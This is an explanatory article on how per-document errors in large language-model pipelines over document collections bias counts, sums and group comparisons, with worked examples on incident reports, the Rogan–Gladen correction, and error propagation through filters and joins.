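# Reliability of document analyses run through thousands of language-model calls

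## How a language model is used to analyse a document collection

A large language model is a program that takes in a text, called the prompt, and produces a text in reply. The prompt can contain a document and an instruction about it in ordinary language, so the model can do work that once needed a human reader, such as deciding whether a complaint concerns billing, finding the date in a contract, or judging whether two names belong to one person. A system can repeat the instruction for every document in a collection, then use ordinary code to turn the answers into a count, a table or a ranking. *DocETL* (Shankar, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) describes journalists in Berkeley who want to find patterns of misconduct in police files that often run to hundreds of pages each. Legal scholars classify court opinions by their style of reasoning, a job that *Analytical Queries for Unstructured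 Data* (Kang, 2025) estimates would take hundreds of scholars by hand.

A data-processing step that a language model carries out from an instruction in ordinary language is usually called a semantic operator. The model is usually called once per document or pair of documents. *SemBench* (Lao, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to database systems of the early 2010s, such as CrowdDB and Qurk, which passed each plain-language instruction to paid workers on platforms like Amazon Mechanical Turk. Language models took over the workers' part and made far larger volumes affordable.

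### One question and 100,000 calls

Suppose a company holds 100,000 incident reports, of which 1,000 truly describe a certain fault, say a valve that stuck during operation. The engineers do not know the figure of 1,000. They ask: how many? A system answers by sending the model one prompt for each report:

> Read the incident report below. Does it describe a valve that stuck open or shut during operation? Answer yes or no. Report: [text of one report]

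The reply is a single word, which the system stores beside the report's number. After 100,000 calls, code counts the yeses. In BigQuery, Google's commercial database, the whole analysis fits in three lines, on the pattern of a query with which Lao and colleagues count pictures of red cars:

```
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM Reports
WHERE AI.IF(report_text, 'the report describes a valve that stuck during operation');
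```

AI.IF evaluates a condition written in natural language and returns true or false, according to Google Cloud's *The AI.IF function*. The counting is exact, so any error in the total comes from wrong or missing replies. According to Google Cloud's *Generative AI overview*, when a call fails, for instance because it exceeds a quota, the function returns an empty value for that row, and under the default settings the query still succeeds, with a warning. A WHERE clause drops rows with empty values, so a failed call has the same effect as a "no". If 5% of the calls failed at random, about 50 of the 1,000 stuck-valve reports would be dropped without the model having judged them.

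The question can also be vague. Kang asks whether an article that mentions COVID-19 only in passing is "about" the disease. The same difficulty arises with a report in which a technician suspected the valve but found nothing wrong with it, and the figure of 1,000 depends on someone having decided whether such reports count.

### Why one prompt will not do

A single prompt asking for the number cannot hold all the reports. Text length is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 400 tokens each, the reports total 40 million tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model with a large capacity, accepts about one million.

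Capacity is the smaller problem, because models count badly well before they reach their maximum input length. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested models on long prompts built from short texts that are easy to label one at a time, and asked for totals and comparisons over all of them. Most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. At 256,000 tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and answered 44.5% of those correctly, while GPT-5.2 attempted 32% and answered 52.8% of those correctly. Stronger models have appeared since, so scores may have risen. When the researchers wrote the correct label next to every item, the scores of four models rose by only 0.79 to 10.9 points. The models could already label the items but failed to find the relevant ones and keep count, and code can do the counting perfectly.

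*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tests models on counting up to 20 marked items in a passage. Across 12 comparisons, it reports that letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, though accuracy still fell as passages grew. The paper's explanation is that errors compound. If each of *N* steps fails independently with probability γ, the chance of an exact count is about (1 − γ)^*N*. With γ at 1%, that chance is 82% for 20 items and almost zero for 1,000.

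Long inputs can also lead a model to stop early. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes a run in which an agent (a model that acts through software tools) was searching a product catalogue. It received a long listing of 100 items, none suitable, mistook the listing for the whole catalogue and concluded that no suitable product existed. The same mistake in a count of incident reports would make the count too low, with no sign that any reports had been missed.

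Aggregating records outside the prompt helps even when they would all fit in it. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) compares the two approaches on 174 matched tasks. The model did better when given a ready-made aggregate than when given the full records, and it also did better across the 94 tasks that fit within its limit. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) suggests three remedies for the steep drop in accuracy on long inputs, one of which is to split aggregation questions into single-document lookups.

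Even when the model analyses each report in a separate call, some of 100,000 calls will be wrong. But each prompt stays short, so the error rate per report need not rise with the size of the collection, and somebody can later check the reply for each report.

A model that sees one report at a time cannot detect that two reports describe the same accident, so the number of reports may differ from the number of accidents. Some material is also hard to divide, such as the transcripts of role-playing games that Bertsch and colleagues include, in which one event may continue for many turns and return much later. A single document can also be too long for one call. Shankar and colleagues warn that a model asked for every instance of misconduct in a file of hundreds of pages may leave some out. Their system can split the file into chunks, add some surrounding context to each, query the chunks separately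 and merge the answers.

### What the operators take in and return

The count of stuck valves uses a filter and an aggregate. Most real questions need other operators as well.

| Operator | Takes in | Returns | With the incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | One document and a condition | Yes or no; the system keeps the yeses | Does this report describe a stuck valve? |
| Extraction | One document and a list of named fields | A value for each field | Date, site and valve model |
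| Classification | One document and a list of categories | One category | Minor, serious or fatal |
| Join | One document from each of two collections, and a condition | Yes or no; the system keeps the matching pairs | Does this repair invoice belong to this incident? |
| Entity resolution | Two names or records, often with their context | Same or different, then one agreed name per group | Are "Plant 4" and "Northside works" one site? |
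| Aggregate | Many documents or rows, often in groups | One figure or text per group | Stuck valves per site |

Two systems can run the same operator in different ways. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unstructured Data Analysis using LLMs*, found two designs for filters. Some systems put the condition into the prompt, as above. Others first extract a field from each document, such as "fault type", and then use code to test that field against the condition. The second design can wrongly exclude a report because of its wording, for example when the extracted fault is "jammed actuator" and the code looks for "stuck valve".

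Joins and entity resolution work on pairs of texts, so the number of possible calls grows much faster than the number of texts. Matching 100,000 reports against 2,000 invoices takes 200 million calls if the system tries every pair. *A Declarative System for Optimizing AI Workloads* (Liu, Russo and colleagues, 2024) gives a price of $5 per million input tokens for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's new model. At that price, the filter over all the reports costs about $200 and the full join about $400,000, counting only the reports' own tokens. Systems therefore skip most pairs, often by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and calling the model only on pairs with similar embeddings. The system misses any true matches among the pairs it skips.

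Entity resolution, which merges different names for the same entity, matters to counts because models do not write names consistently. Shankar and colleagues give the example of a policeman whom the model extracts as "Officer Smith" from one document and "J. Smith" from another, which results in two incomplete summaries of the same man. Their operator asks the model whether pairs of names match, then has it choose one form for each group. This lowers the count of distinct officers without changing the number of documents.

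An aggregate may be calculated from stored replies by simple arithmetic, or the model may generate it, for example by summarising all reports from one site. The long-prompt problem returns when the model generates the aggregate, so systems process the group in batches. DocETL carries a running result and notes from one batch to the next, and LOTUS merges partial answers in a tree.

Five systems recur in the research:

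- LOTUS, which *Semantic Operators* (2024) introduces, adds filters, joins, rankings, groupings and aggregates to a common Python tool for tables.
- Palimpzest, the system of Liu and colleagues, takes a short program of filters and extractions and picks models and methods to suit the user's priorities on cost, speed and quality.
- DocETL, from Shankar and colleagues, uses a model to rewrite a user's sequence of operators into smaller steps in the hope of better accuracy.
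- ThalamusDB is a research database with semantic filters and joins over text, images and audio.
- BigQuery's AI functions bring filtering, classification, scoring and summarising by Google's Gemini models into SQL.

### Measuring the errors

Suppose the filter is right about 98% of the reports that describe a stuck valve and about 98% of those that do not.

| | Report truly describes the fault | Report does not | Total |
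|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers yes | 980 | 1,980 | 2,960 |
| Model answers no | 20 | 97,020 | 97,040 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The system's answer to "how many?" is 2,960, almost three times the truth.

Prevalence is the share of the collection that truly matches, here 1%. Recall is the share of true matches that the filter finds, here 980 of 1,000, or 98%. Specificity is the share of non-matches that it rejects, here 97,020 of 99,000, also 98%. Precision is the share of accepted reports that truly match, here 980 of 2,960, or only 33%. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), here 0.49. Lao and colleagues use F1 to score lists of retrieved items. They score counts by relative error, the absolute difference between the reported and true counts divided by the true count, here (2,960 − 1,000)/1,000, or 196%.

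Accuracy per document is the share of all replies that are right, and it doesn't show whether the mistakes are missed reports or false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 documents are true reports and the filter is right on 98,000, for an accuracy of 98%. If all 2,000 mistakes are false alarms, the filter counts 3,000 reports. If it misses 500 true reports and raises 1,500 false alarms, it counts 2,000. If it misses all 1,000 true reports and raises 1,000 false alarms, it counts exactly 1,000, which is the correct total, but every document it counted is wrong. A filter that always answers "no" counts zero reports, yet its accuracy is 99%, higher than in any of these cases.

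Bias is error in one direction that does not average out as documents or runs are added. In the table it is +1,960, which follows from prevalence, recall and specificity alone. Variance is scatter around the average result. If the filter misjudged reports at random, independently in each run, the count would typically land within about 44 of 2,960. Averaging ten runs would reduce this scatter, but the bias would stay at +1,960.

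### Three things to compare a result with

Filling in the two-by-two table requires knowing the correct answers. In practice, researchers compare results with one of three things, and a high score against one does not guarantee a high score against the others.

Human labels come closest to the truth. Lao and colleagues take collections that people have already labelled and run each query twice, once with the model's judgements and once with the human labels. Deng and colleagues had 30 graduate students spend more than 10,000 hours annotating five collections, one of which has 100,000 documents. Human labels also contain mistakes. Bertsch and colleagues screened existing labelled datasets and removed up to 0.635% of the examples in each, many of them clearly mislabelled. The same rate among the incident reports would mean 635 doubtful labels, a large number compared with 1,000 true cases.

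A reference model is a stronger model whose answers are used in place of human labels. Liu and colleagues mention comparison with an expensive "champion" model as a fallback when labels are lacking. LOTUS bases its guarantees on a reference model. A cheap model scores every document, and the system accepts those above one threshold, rejects those below another and sends the rest to the strong model. It sets the thresholds from a sample so that recall and precision reach a chosen target with a chosen probability. Both are measured against the answers the strong model would have given on its own. If the strong model is the filter in the table, a cheap plan that reproduces all its answers scores 100% on both measures and reports 2,960 stuck valves.

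The last comparison is between repeated runs of the same system. Lao and colleagues repeat each experiment five times and report the spread. Agreement between runs is evidence that a result is repeatable, but it doesn't show that the result is correct, since a filter could return 2,960 in all five runs and be wrong each time.

### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Calculation and proof show how given error rates affect a count or a chain of steps, but the rates have to come from elsewhere. Repeating a run unchanged measures how much the answer varies. Runs with other prompts or models measure how much it depends on the analyst's choices among reasonable alternatives. Benchmarks with human labels measure accuracy, but on other people's documents. Researchers test whether a second model call catches the first call's mistakes by giving it known errors that they have planted or collected.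 Tracing an answer back to its source text checks only whether the document supports it. Having people check a random sample can estimate the error rate in the collection being analysed, within limits that depend on the sample size and how rare the error is. Reports from deployed systems describe the errors people met in real use and the checks they found practical.

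## How per-document errors turn into wrong counts

A filter's count mixes true matches that the model accepted with non-matches that it accepted by mistake. Write *N* for the number of documents, *p* for prevalence, *r* for recall and *c* for specificity. The collection holds *Np* true matches, and the filter accepts a share *r* of them. It also holds *N*(1 − *p*) non-matches, and the filter wrongly accepts a share 1 − *c* of those, the false positive rate. On average, then:

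> expected count = *N*[*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)]

If the earlier filter for the 100,000 incident reports had a recall of 0.95 instead of 0.98, with specificity still at 0.98, it would find 950 of the 1,000 stuck valves and still raise 1,980 false alarms. It would therefore count 2,930 stuck valves, even though about 98% of its answers would be right.

In a collection where 30,000 reports describe a stuck valve, the same filter misses 1,500 of them and raises 1,400 false alarms, so it counts 29,900. That total is nearly correct because the two kinds of error happen to almost cancel. The model itself has not improved, and its share of right answers has slipped to 97.1%.

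| True matches in 100,000 | Filter reports | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | undefined |
| 100 | 2,093 | +1,993% |
| 1,000 | 2,930 | +193% |
| 10,000 | 11,300 | +13% |
| 30,000 | 29,900 | −0.3% |
| 60,000 | 57,800 | −3.7% |

The mistakes cancel exactly when prevalence equals (1 − *c*)/(2 − *r* − *c*), which is 28.6% for this filter. Below that prevalence the filter counts too many documents, and above it too few. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same threshold for models that grade other models' answers as correct or incorrect. A judge of this kind is a semantic filter whose condition is "this answer is correct". A judge with a specificity of 0.7 and a recall of 0.9 overestimates the accuracy of any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and underestimates it for any model above 75%.

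For a rare condition, the accuracy of the count depends almost entirely on specificity. Perfect recall would move the stuck-valve count further from the truth, to 2,980. To report no more than 1,100, the filter could accept at most 150 of the 99,000 other reports, which requires a specificity of about 99.85%. The rarer the condition, the higher the specificity needed. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pinterest. If 0.1% of the content violates a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the items it flags are false detections.

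Other classifiers can produce wrong counts in the same way. Researchers call the method of counting a classifier's outputs without correction "classify and count", and *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) shows that it is usually biased. *Learning to Sample* (2019), a paper on counting in databases, warns of "wildly skewed estimates" when false positives and false negatives do not balance.

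### Bias and scatter

The excess of 1,930 reports is bias. If the model errs independently on each report, the variance of the count is *Npr*(1 − *r*) + *N*(1 − *p*)*c*(1 − *c*), or about 1,988 here, which gives a standard deviation of about 45. An error bar based on this standard deviation would make the count look precise, even though the true figure of 1,000 is more than 40 standard deviations below it.

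A larger collection shrinks the error bar further but does not correct the count. With a million reports and 10,000 stuck valves, the filter counts about 29,300, with a standard deviation of 141. The scatter falls from 1.5% of the count to 0.5%, but the count is still 193% too high. Dobi and colleagues conclude that, for their own system, labelling more items does not make the estimate more trustworthy when label quality is the limiting factor, and that the work has to go into the prompt and human validation.

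A model can produce this kind of bias even if it does not lean towards "yes". *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random error, which pushes labels in no consistent direction, from systematic error, such as always misjudging a certain topic, and warns that both can bias later analyses even when accuracy is high. The earlier filter erred on 2% of matches and 2% of non-matches, so it had no such leaning, but it still counted 1,960 too many matches because there were 99 times as many non-matches to get wrong.

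Assuming that errors are independent is also optimistic. Suppose the 99,000 reports without a stuck valve consist of 990 batches of 100 near-identical forms, each with some standard wording about valves, and the model gives every form in a batch the same answer. The model still raises 1,980 false alarms on average, but they come in groups of 100, so the standard deviation of their number rises from about 45 to about 440. In general, if the errors within a batch of *n* documents have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ.

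Even a tiny correlation matters if it extends across the whole collection, as when an ambiguous word in the prompt affects every report. With ρ at 0.001 across all the non-matches, the standard deviation is again about 440, or 15% of the count, and it is still 15% for a million reports. An analyst who uses one prompt gets one draw from this wider spread. Every rerun uses the same ambiguous word, so the analyst can't distinguish the resulting error from bias by rerunning the prompt.

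Asking a model the same question several times does not produce independent ratings. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected ten ratings per item from seven open-weight models, including Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, on whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. On the test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between ratings of one item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings held as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. These figures don't show how strongly errors on different documents are correlated, which is needed to estimate the error in a count.

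### Comparing groups

Analysts often care less about a total than about a comparison: does one plant have more stuck valves than another? One might hope that the bias drops out, and sometimes most of it does. The expected share of reports that the filter accepts can be written as

> observed rate = (1 − *c*) + *p*(*r* + *c* − 1)

If the filter has the same recall and specificity on two groups, subtracting one measured rate from the other removes the constant 1 − *c*, and the result is the true difference multiplied by *r* + *c* − 1, here 0.93. Suppose 3% of reports from one plant and 1% from another describe a stuck valve. The filter accepts 4.79% and 2.93%, which puts the plants in the right order with a gap of 1.86 percentage points instead of 2. The ratio is much less accurate, because the first plant's true rate is three times the second's but its measured rate is only 1.6 times as high.

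If error rates differ between plants, even their order can be wrong. Suppose both plants have a true prevalence of 1% and the filter has a recall of 0.95 at both, but its specificity is 0.98 at the first and 0.97 at the second, perhaps because the second plant's staff mention valves in every routine inspection. The filter then accepts 2.93% of reports from the first and 3.92% from the second. With 50,000 reports from each plant, this false difference is more than eight standard errors, so it will be highly significant in any test that treats the labels as correct.

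*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a gap of this kind in real data. Mistral Large graded answers by two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma's accuracy was actually 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but the judge's raw grades put it 12.7 points lower. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (*r* + *c* − 1 was 0.09) and did better with Qwen's (0.38), a difference that a single accuracy figure for the judge would have hidden.

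Checking for this requires labels in every group. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a study of how English speakers use the verb "consider", broke its errors down by decade and type of text. In one task, error rates ranged from 0% for television and film to 1.52% for academic writing, and the paper concludes that the errors would hardly affect its linguistic patterns. That may be right, but the task produced only 14 errors, too few to estimate a reliable rate for each group. A 1.5-point difference in error rates would also have little effect on a comparison of shares near 50%, but could outweigh the real difference between shares near 1%.

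### Sums and averages

A wrong yes-or-no answer changes a count by only one, but there is no limit to how much a misread amount can change a sum. Suppose a model reads 1,000 contracts worth $100,000 each and gets 999 right but records one as $100 million. Its extraction accuracy is 99.9%, but the total is $199.9 million, almost double the true $100 million.

Mistakes in amounts don't readily cancel out, because overstatements can be much larger than understatements. Dropping three zeros from one of these $100,000 contracts lowers the total by $99,900, and missing the contract entirely lowers it by $100,000. Adding three zeros raises the total by $99.9 million, and it would take about a thousand dropped-zero mistakes to offset that. The median would stay at $100,000 in this example, so a large gap between mean and median is worth investigating, though real contract values are often skewed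 too.

In June 2025 ProPublica reported on a tool that a programmer, Sahil Lavingia, had built for the US Department of Government Efficiency to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool used older OpenAI models to extract details such as each contract's total value. It listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. Those entries alone would add $37.4 billion to a total. ProPublica analyzed the prompts and found some of the causes. The model sometimes received an outdated version of a contract with a misleadingly large value, and sometimes picked an irrelevant number off the page. It saw only the first 10,000 characters of any document. Lavingia said that department staff later corrected the errors. Many of the errors were large, identical and in the same direction, which is about the worst case for a sum. They were also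 easy to catch, because sorting the table by value would have grouped the repeated figures together.

Filter errors also affect sums. Suppose repairing a stuck valve costs $5,000 and the other incidents cost $1,000 each. The true total for stuck valves is $5 million. The filter from the start of this section captures $4.75 million of that and adds $1.98 million from false alarms, for a total of $6.73 million. The same labels therefore make the total 35% too high and the number of stuck valves 193% too high, while the average cost per valve comes out at about $2,300, less than half the true $5,000.

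For a sum, the error rate that matters is therefore the rate per dollar. Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest face the same issue with views. Their system estimates the share of views that went to violating content, so popular posts weigh more, and a few of them can dominate a day's estimate when violations are rare. If the model also finds popular posts harder to judge, error rates measured on an ordinary test set won't apply to the estimate. Pinterest therefore draws its validation sample by the same weighted method as the main sample. When the estimate jumps, experts review the flagged posts that influence it most.

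### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the error rates are known, the bias can be undone. Rearranging the formula for the observed rate gives

> corrected prevalence = (observed rate + *c* − 1) / (*r* + *c* − 1)

For the stuck valves, this is (0.0293 − 0.02)/0.93 = 0.01, or 1,000 reports, which is the true count. The correction fixes only the total and does not show which of the 2,930 accepted reports were wrongly accepted.

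The formula is named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who presented it for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). In their abstract, they call the frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) traces the idea back at least to work by Gart and Buck in 1966. In machine learning it is called "adjusted count".

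Lee and colleagues applied it to language-model judges, and others have since used it. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, applies it when a model judges open-ended answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to GPT-5.4's labels for whether 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar.

When a condition is rare, a small error in the assumed specificity can greatly change the corrected count, because the correction subtracts one large number from another. With a specificity of 0.98, it subtracts 2,000 presumed false alarms from the 2,930 accepted reports and divides the remaining 930 by 0.93, which gives 1,000. If an analyst assumes a specificity of 0.975 instead, the correction subtracts 2,500 and divides the remaining 430 by 0.925, which gives about 465.

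| Specificity the analyst assumes (truth: 0.98) | Corrected count (truth: 1,000) |
|---|---|
| 0.985 | 1,529 |
| 0.980 | 1,000 |
| 0.975 | 465 |
| 0.970 | −76 |

A similar mistake about recall does little harm. Assuming 0.90 instead of 0.95 gives a count of 1,057. A negative count at least makes it obvious that something is wrong, but *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* replaces negative results with zero. This happens whenever GPT-5.4 labels fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar. That threshold is the estimated false positive rate, based on three mistakes on 94 pairs. By a standard calculation, this result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

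The uncertainty has a formula as well, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give for epidemiologists. Let *q* be the observed rate over *n* documents, and suppose people have labelled *m*₀ non-matches and *m*₁ matches in order to estimate *c* and *r*. Then

> variance ≈ [*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *p*²*r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁] / (*r* + *c* − 1)²

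Running the filter over more documents shrinks only the term with *n* in it. Lee and colleagues point out that even unlimited machine labels would leave all the uncertainty that comes from the human labels. When *p* is small, nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the *m*₀ term, so the human labels on non-matches matter most. Edwards and colleagues give an example from an East African study in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, because specificity was estimated from only 32 people without the virus.

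For the stuck valves, estimating specificity to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 human-labelled non-matches, and the corrected count then has a 95% interval of roughly 460 to 1,540. But people would have to label about 3,030 randomly chosen reports to get that many non-matches, and the share of stuck valves in that sample gives an estimate with a narrower interval, roughly 650 to 1,350. Human labels alone tend to give a better estimate than the corrected model count when the false positive rate exceeds the prevalence. Lee and colleagues map out which combinations of recall, specificity and prevalence favour each method.

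The best argument for the correction is that it can use labels from a different collection. Lee and colleagues prove that it stays valid when prevalence differs between the labelled set and the target, provided that recall and specificity carry over, and they show that rival methods can go wrong in that situation. In Fiedler's biology test, the rates did not carry over. Correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of rates turned Gemma's raw 12.7-point deficit into a 33-point deficit, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49, although Gemma was truly ahead. Using separate rates for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was ahead. A variant of prediction-powered inference, which combines model output with human labels from each group, got the direction right but put Gemma's lead at 15 points, about three times its true size.

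*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), a comparison that Fiedler cites, found that other estimators can be less noisy when labels from the target collection are available. Pinterest leaves the correction off by default and switches it on when, among other triggers, the estimated false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. For the stuck-valve filter, the false positive rate is two thirds of the measured prevalence, far above that threshold. The correction is therefore most necessary for rare conditions, where it is also least stable.

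### Where the error rates come from

This section has so far treated recall and specificity as known. They can vary from document to document, because the formula for a total uses their averages over the matches and the non-matches. But those averages must be the ones for this collection, prompt and model. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) states the assumption behind borrowing them from elsewhere, which is that matching documents in the labelled set must resemble those in the target, and likewise for non-matching documents. Testing a filter on neatly typed reports gives little assurance about how it performs on handwritten ones, and no calculation on the typed reports will reveal the difference.

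Some statistical methods estimate error rates from repeated ratings, such as a model's own answers, without any human labels. They assume that the ratings of an item are independent once its true label is fixed. Zhang and Martinez tried the standard version in 42 settings, combining their seven models with three prompts and two test sets. Its 95% intervals for the false positive rate never contained the value computed from human labels. It also underestimated the total error rate every time, because a model that repeats the same mistake ten times looks reliable. Their own version allows for correlation between ratings, and its intervals contained the right value 90% of the time on the balanced test set. When a model could barely separate matches from non-matches, improving the prevalence estimates still required human labels.

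Edwards and colleagues note that some combinations of recall and specificity could never have produced the observed rate. If the filter accepts 2.93% of the reports and does better than chance, its average false positive rate cannot be much above 2.93%, so its specificity must be at least about 97.07%. This limit does little to narrow the estimate. With a recall of 0.95 and any specificity from 97.07% to 100%, the true number of stuck valves could be anything from zero to about 3,080.

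## How errors pass through chains of steps

Most questions about a collection take more than one model call per document. Suppose the engineers want the number of stuck valves at each site. A filter keeps the reports that describe a stuck valve, an extraction step pulls the site from each remaining report, and ordinary code counts the reports for each site.

Suppose Plant 4 had 400 stuck valves and Plant 7 had 40. The filter misses 5% of them at both plants and raises no false alarms. The extraction then assigns 5% of Plant 4's remaining reports to Plant 7, perhaps because they also mention a repair shop there.

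| | Plant 4 | Plant 7 |
|---|---|---|
| True stuck valves | 400 | 40 |
| Left after the filter | 380 | 38 |
| Counted after the extraction | 361 | 57 |

The extraction cannot recover the 22 reports that the filter dropped, because it never receives them. The 19 Plant 4 reports misread as Plant 7's make both plants' counts wrong. They are a small share of Plant 4's reports but a third of Plant 7's final count, which ends up more than 40% too high. Adding up the sites would not reveal the mistake, because the two plants total 418 reports both before and after the extraction. The engineers see only the final counts, 361 for Plant 4 and 57 for Plant 7, and both look plausible.

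Later steps can still remove false alarms, but they can't recover missed reports. Suppose a report about a leaking seal passes a filter for stuck valves. An extraction step that asks only for the site won't expose the error, because every report names a site. If it also asks for the position in which the valve stuck, an empty field can expose the false alarm, provided the model leaves the field blank instead of guessing.

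### Three filters in a row

Suppose the engineers want only reports that meet three conditions: a valve stuck, it happened during start-up, and someone was hurt. The system runs three filters, and a report must pass all of them. Of the 1,000 reports that truly meet all three conditions, each filter on its own passes 900.

If the filters miss reports independently, the share that passes all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or 729 reports. If no report gives trouble to more than one filter, the filters lose 100 reports each, 300 in total, and overall recall is 0.7. If the same 100 reports defeat all three filters, the chain loses only those 100 and recall is 0.9. In general, for filters with recalls *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on:

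> 1 − [(1 − *r*₁) + (1 − *r*₂) + …] ≤ overall recall ≤ the smallest *r*

with zero as the floor. Independence gives a figure near the bottom of the range here because rare misses seldom coincide by chance. Real filters probably share some difficult documents, such as bad scans, which would push recall above 0.729. The range widens quickly as the chain grows. Ten such filters have an overall recall of 0.35 if they are independent, and anything from 0 to 0.9 if they are not.

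Even these bounds hold only if each step's recall is measured on the documents that meet every condition. *The Stretto Execution Engine for Semantic Data Systems* (Sanmartino, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one filter for medical images with signs of pneumonia and another for signs of lung cancer. Good results on each disease separately do not guarantee that the pair will work on images that show both. Suppose 1,000 images show pneumonia and 100 of those also show cancer. A pneumonia filter that finds 900 of the 1,000 has a recall of 0.9, but if the 100 it misses are the ones that also show cancer, the chain finds none of the images with both diseases.

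False alarms come mostly from near misses, which here are reports that meet two of the three conditions. If each filter has a specificity of 0.98 and errs independently, a report that meets none of the conditions gets through about 8 times in a million. A near miss gets through 1.6% of the time, because only one filter has to pass it wrongly. So 10,000 near misses would produce about 162 false alarms, while 89,000 reports that meet none of the conditions would produce fewer than one.

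Multiplying accuracies is even worse. Suppose the filter from the previous section, with a recall of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98, is followed by an extraction step that reads the site correctly 95% of the time. The product of the two accuracies is 93%, yet two thirds of the rows in the result are false alarms. Most of the filter's 98% accuracy comes from reports it rejected, which never reach the result. The product also assumes that every mistake makes the final result wrong, but a date can be off by one day without changing a count by year.

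### False matches in joins

Joining 1,000 incident reports with 1,000 repair invoices creates a million possible pairs. If each report matches exactly one invoice, 1,000 pairs are true and 999,000 are false. A model with 99.9% specificity wrongly accepts 0.1% of the false pairs, or 999 of them. Even if it also finds every true pair, its precision is only about 50%.

Larger collections make this worse, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of records. For 10,000 reports and 10,000 invoices, the same model would produce about 100,000 false pairs alongside 10,000 true ones. False pairs also cause errors in later steps. If the engineers add up the invoices across all matched pairs in the smaller join, each invoice is counted about twice on average, so the repair total is roughly double the true amount.

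Skipping unlikely pairs greatly reduces the number of false matches. If an embedding comparison keeps the 20 most similar invoices for each report, the model judges 20,000 pairs instead of a million, and a 0.1% error rate produces about 19 false matches. But the remaining pairs look the most alike, so the model will probably err more often on them. A 2% error rate would produce about 380 false matches. The same arithmetic applies to entity resolution.

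A join can itself be a chain of steps. In one method that Sanmartino and colleagues use, the model first extracts a diagnosis from each patient report and a disease name from each description, and the system then compares the extracted values. A wrong diagnosis carries into every comparison for that patient, so false matches tend to occur in groups.

### Measuring the whole pipeline at once

Stretto, a system that Sanmartino and colleagues built, chooses cheaper ways to run a pipeline while keeping its recall and precision above targets that the user sets. It draws 100 random rows from the pipeline's input and runs every available version of every operator on them, including small models, large models and cheap similarity tests. It stores all the replies, so it can work out what any combination of versions would have returned without calling a model again, and it doesn't have to multiply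 the steps' separate scores.

For each combination, Stretto compares the final rows with those returned by its best version of the pipeline, and counts the matching, extra and missing rows. A report that two filters both wrongly reject counts as one missing row, so the count already includes the effect of any overlap between the filters' errors. Stretto handles joins the same way, as filters over all possible pairs.

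A sample of 100 rows leaves a lot of uncertainty about recall, so Stretto relies on a lower bound. Suppose the best version returns 40 of the sampled rows and a cheaper combination finds 38 of those, for an observed recall of 95%. If every recall is equally likely beforehand, the 38 hits and 2 misses give a Beta(39, 3) distribution, whose 5th percentile is about 85%. Stretto would accept this combination for a recall target of 80% but not for one of 90%.

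A sample of this size is too small for rare conditions. To establish with 95% confidence that recall is above 90%, Stretto needs at least 28 matching rows in the sample and no misses among them. If 1% of rows match, 100 rows contain about one match, and collecting 28 would take about 2,800 rows. When Stretto can't meet a target, it uses its best and most expensive version.

Sanmartino and colleagues tested this on five datasets with 60 to 80 queries each, using two 2024 models, Llama 3.1 for text and LLaVA-NeXT for images. They compared it with LOTUS's method, which sets a separate target for each operator. To set those targets, they split the overall target evenly, assuming that operators err independently. LOTUS's method missed the recall target in 7.6% of queries and the precision target in 7.1%, above the 5% that the guarantee allows. The independence assumption did not fail badly here,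 but the queries had at most four semantic operators. In a separate comparison within Stretto, splitting the target evenly also increased running time by 19%, because it required the same quality for easy and hard steps.

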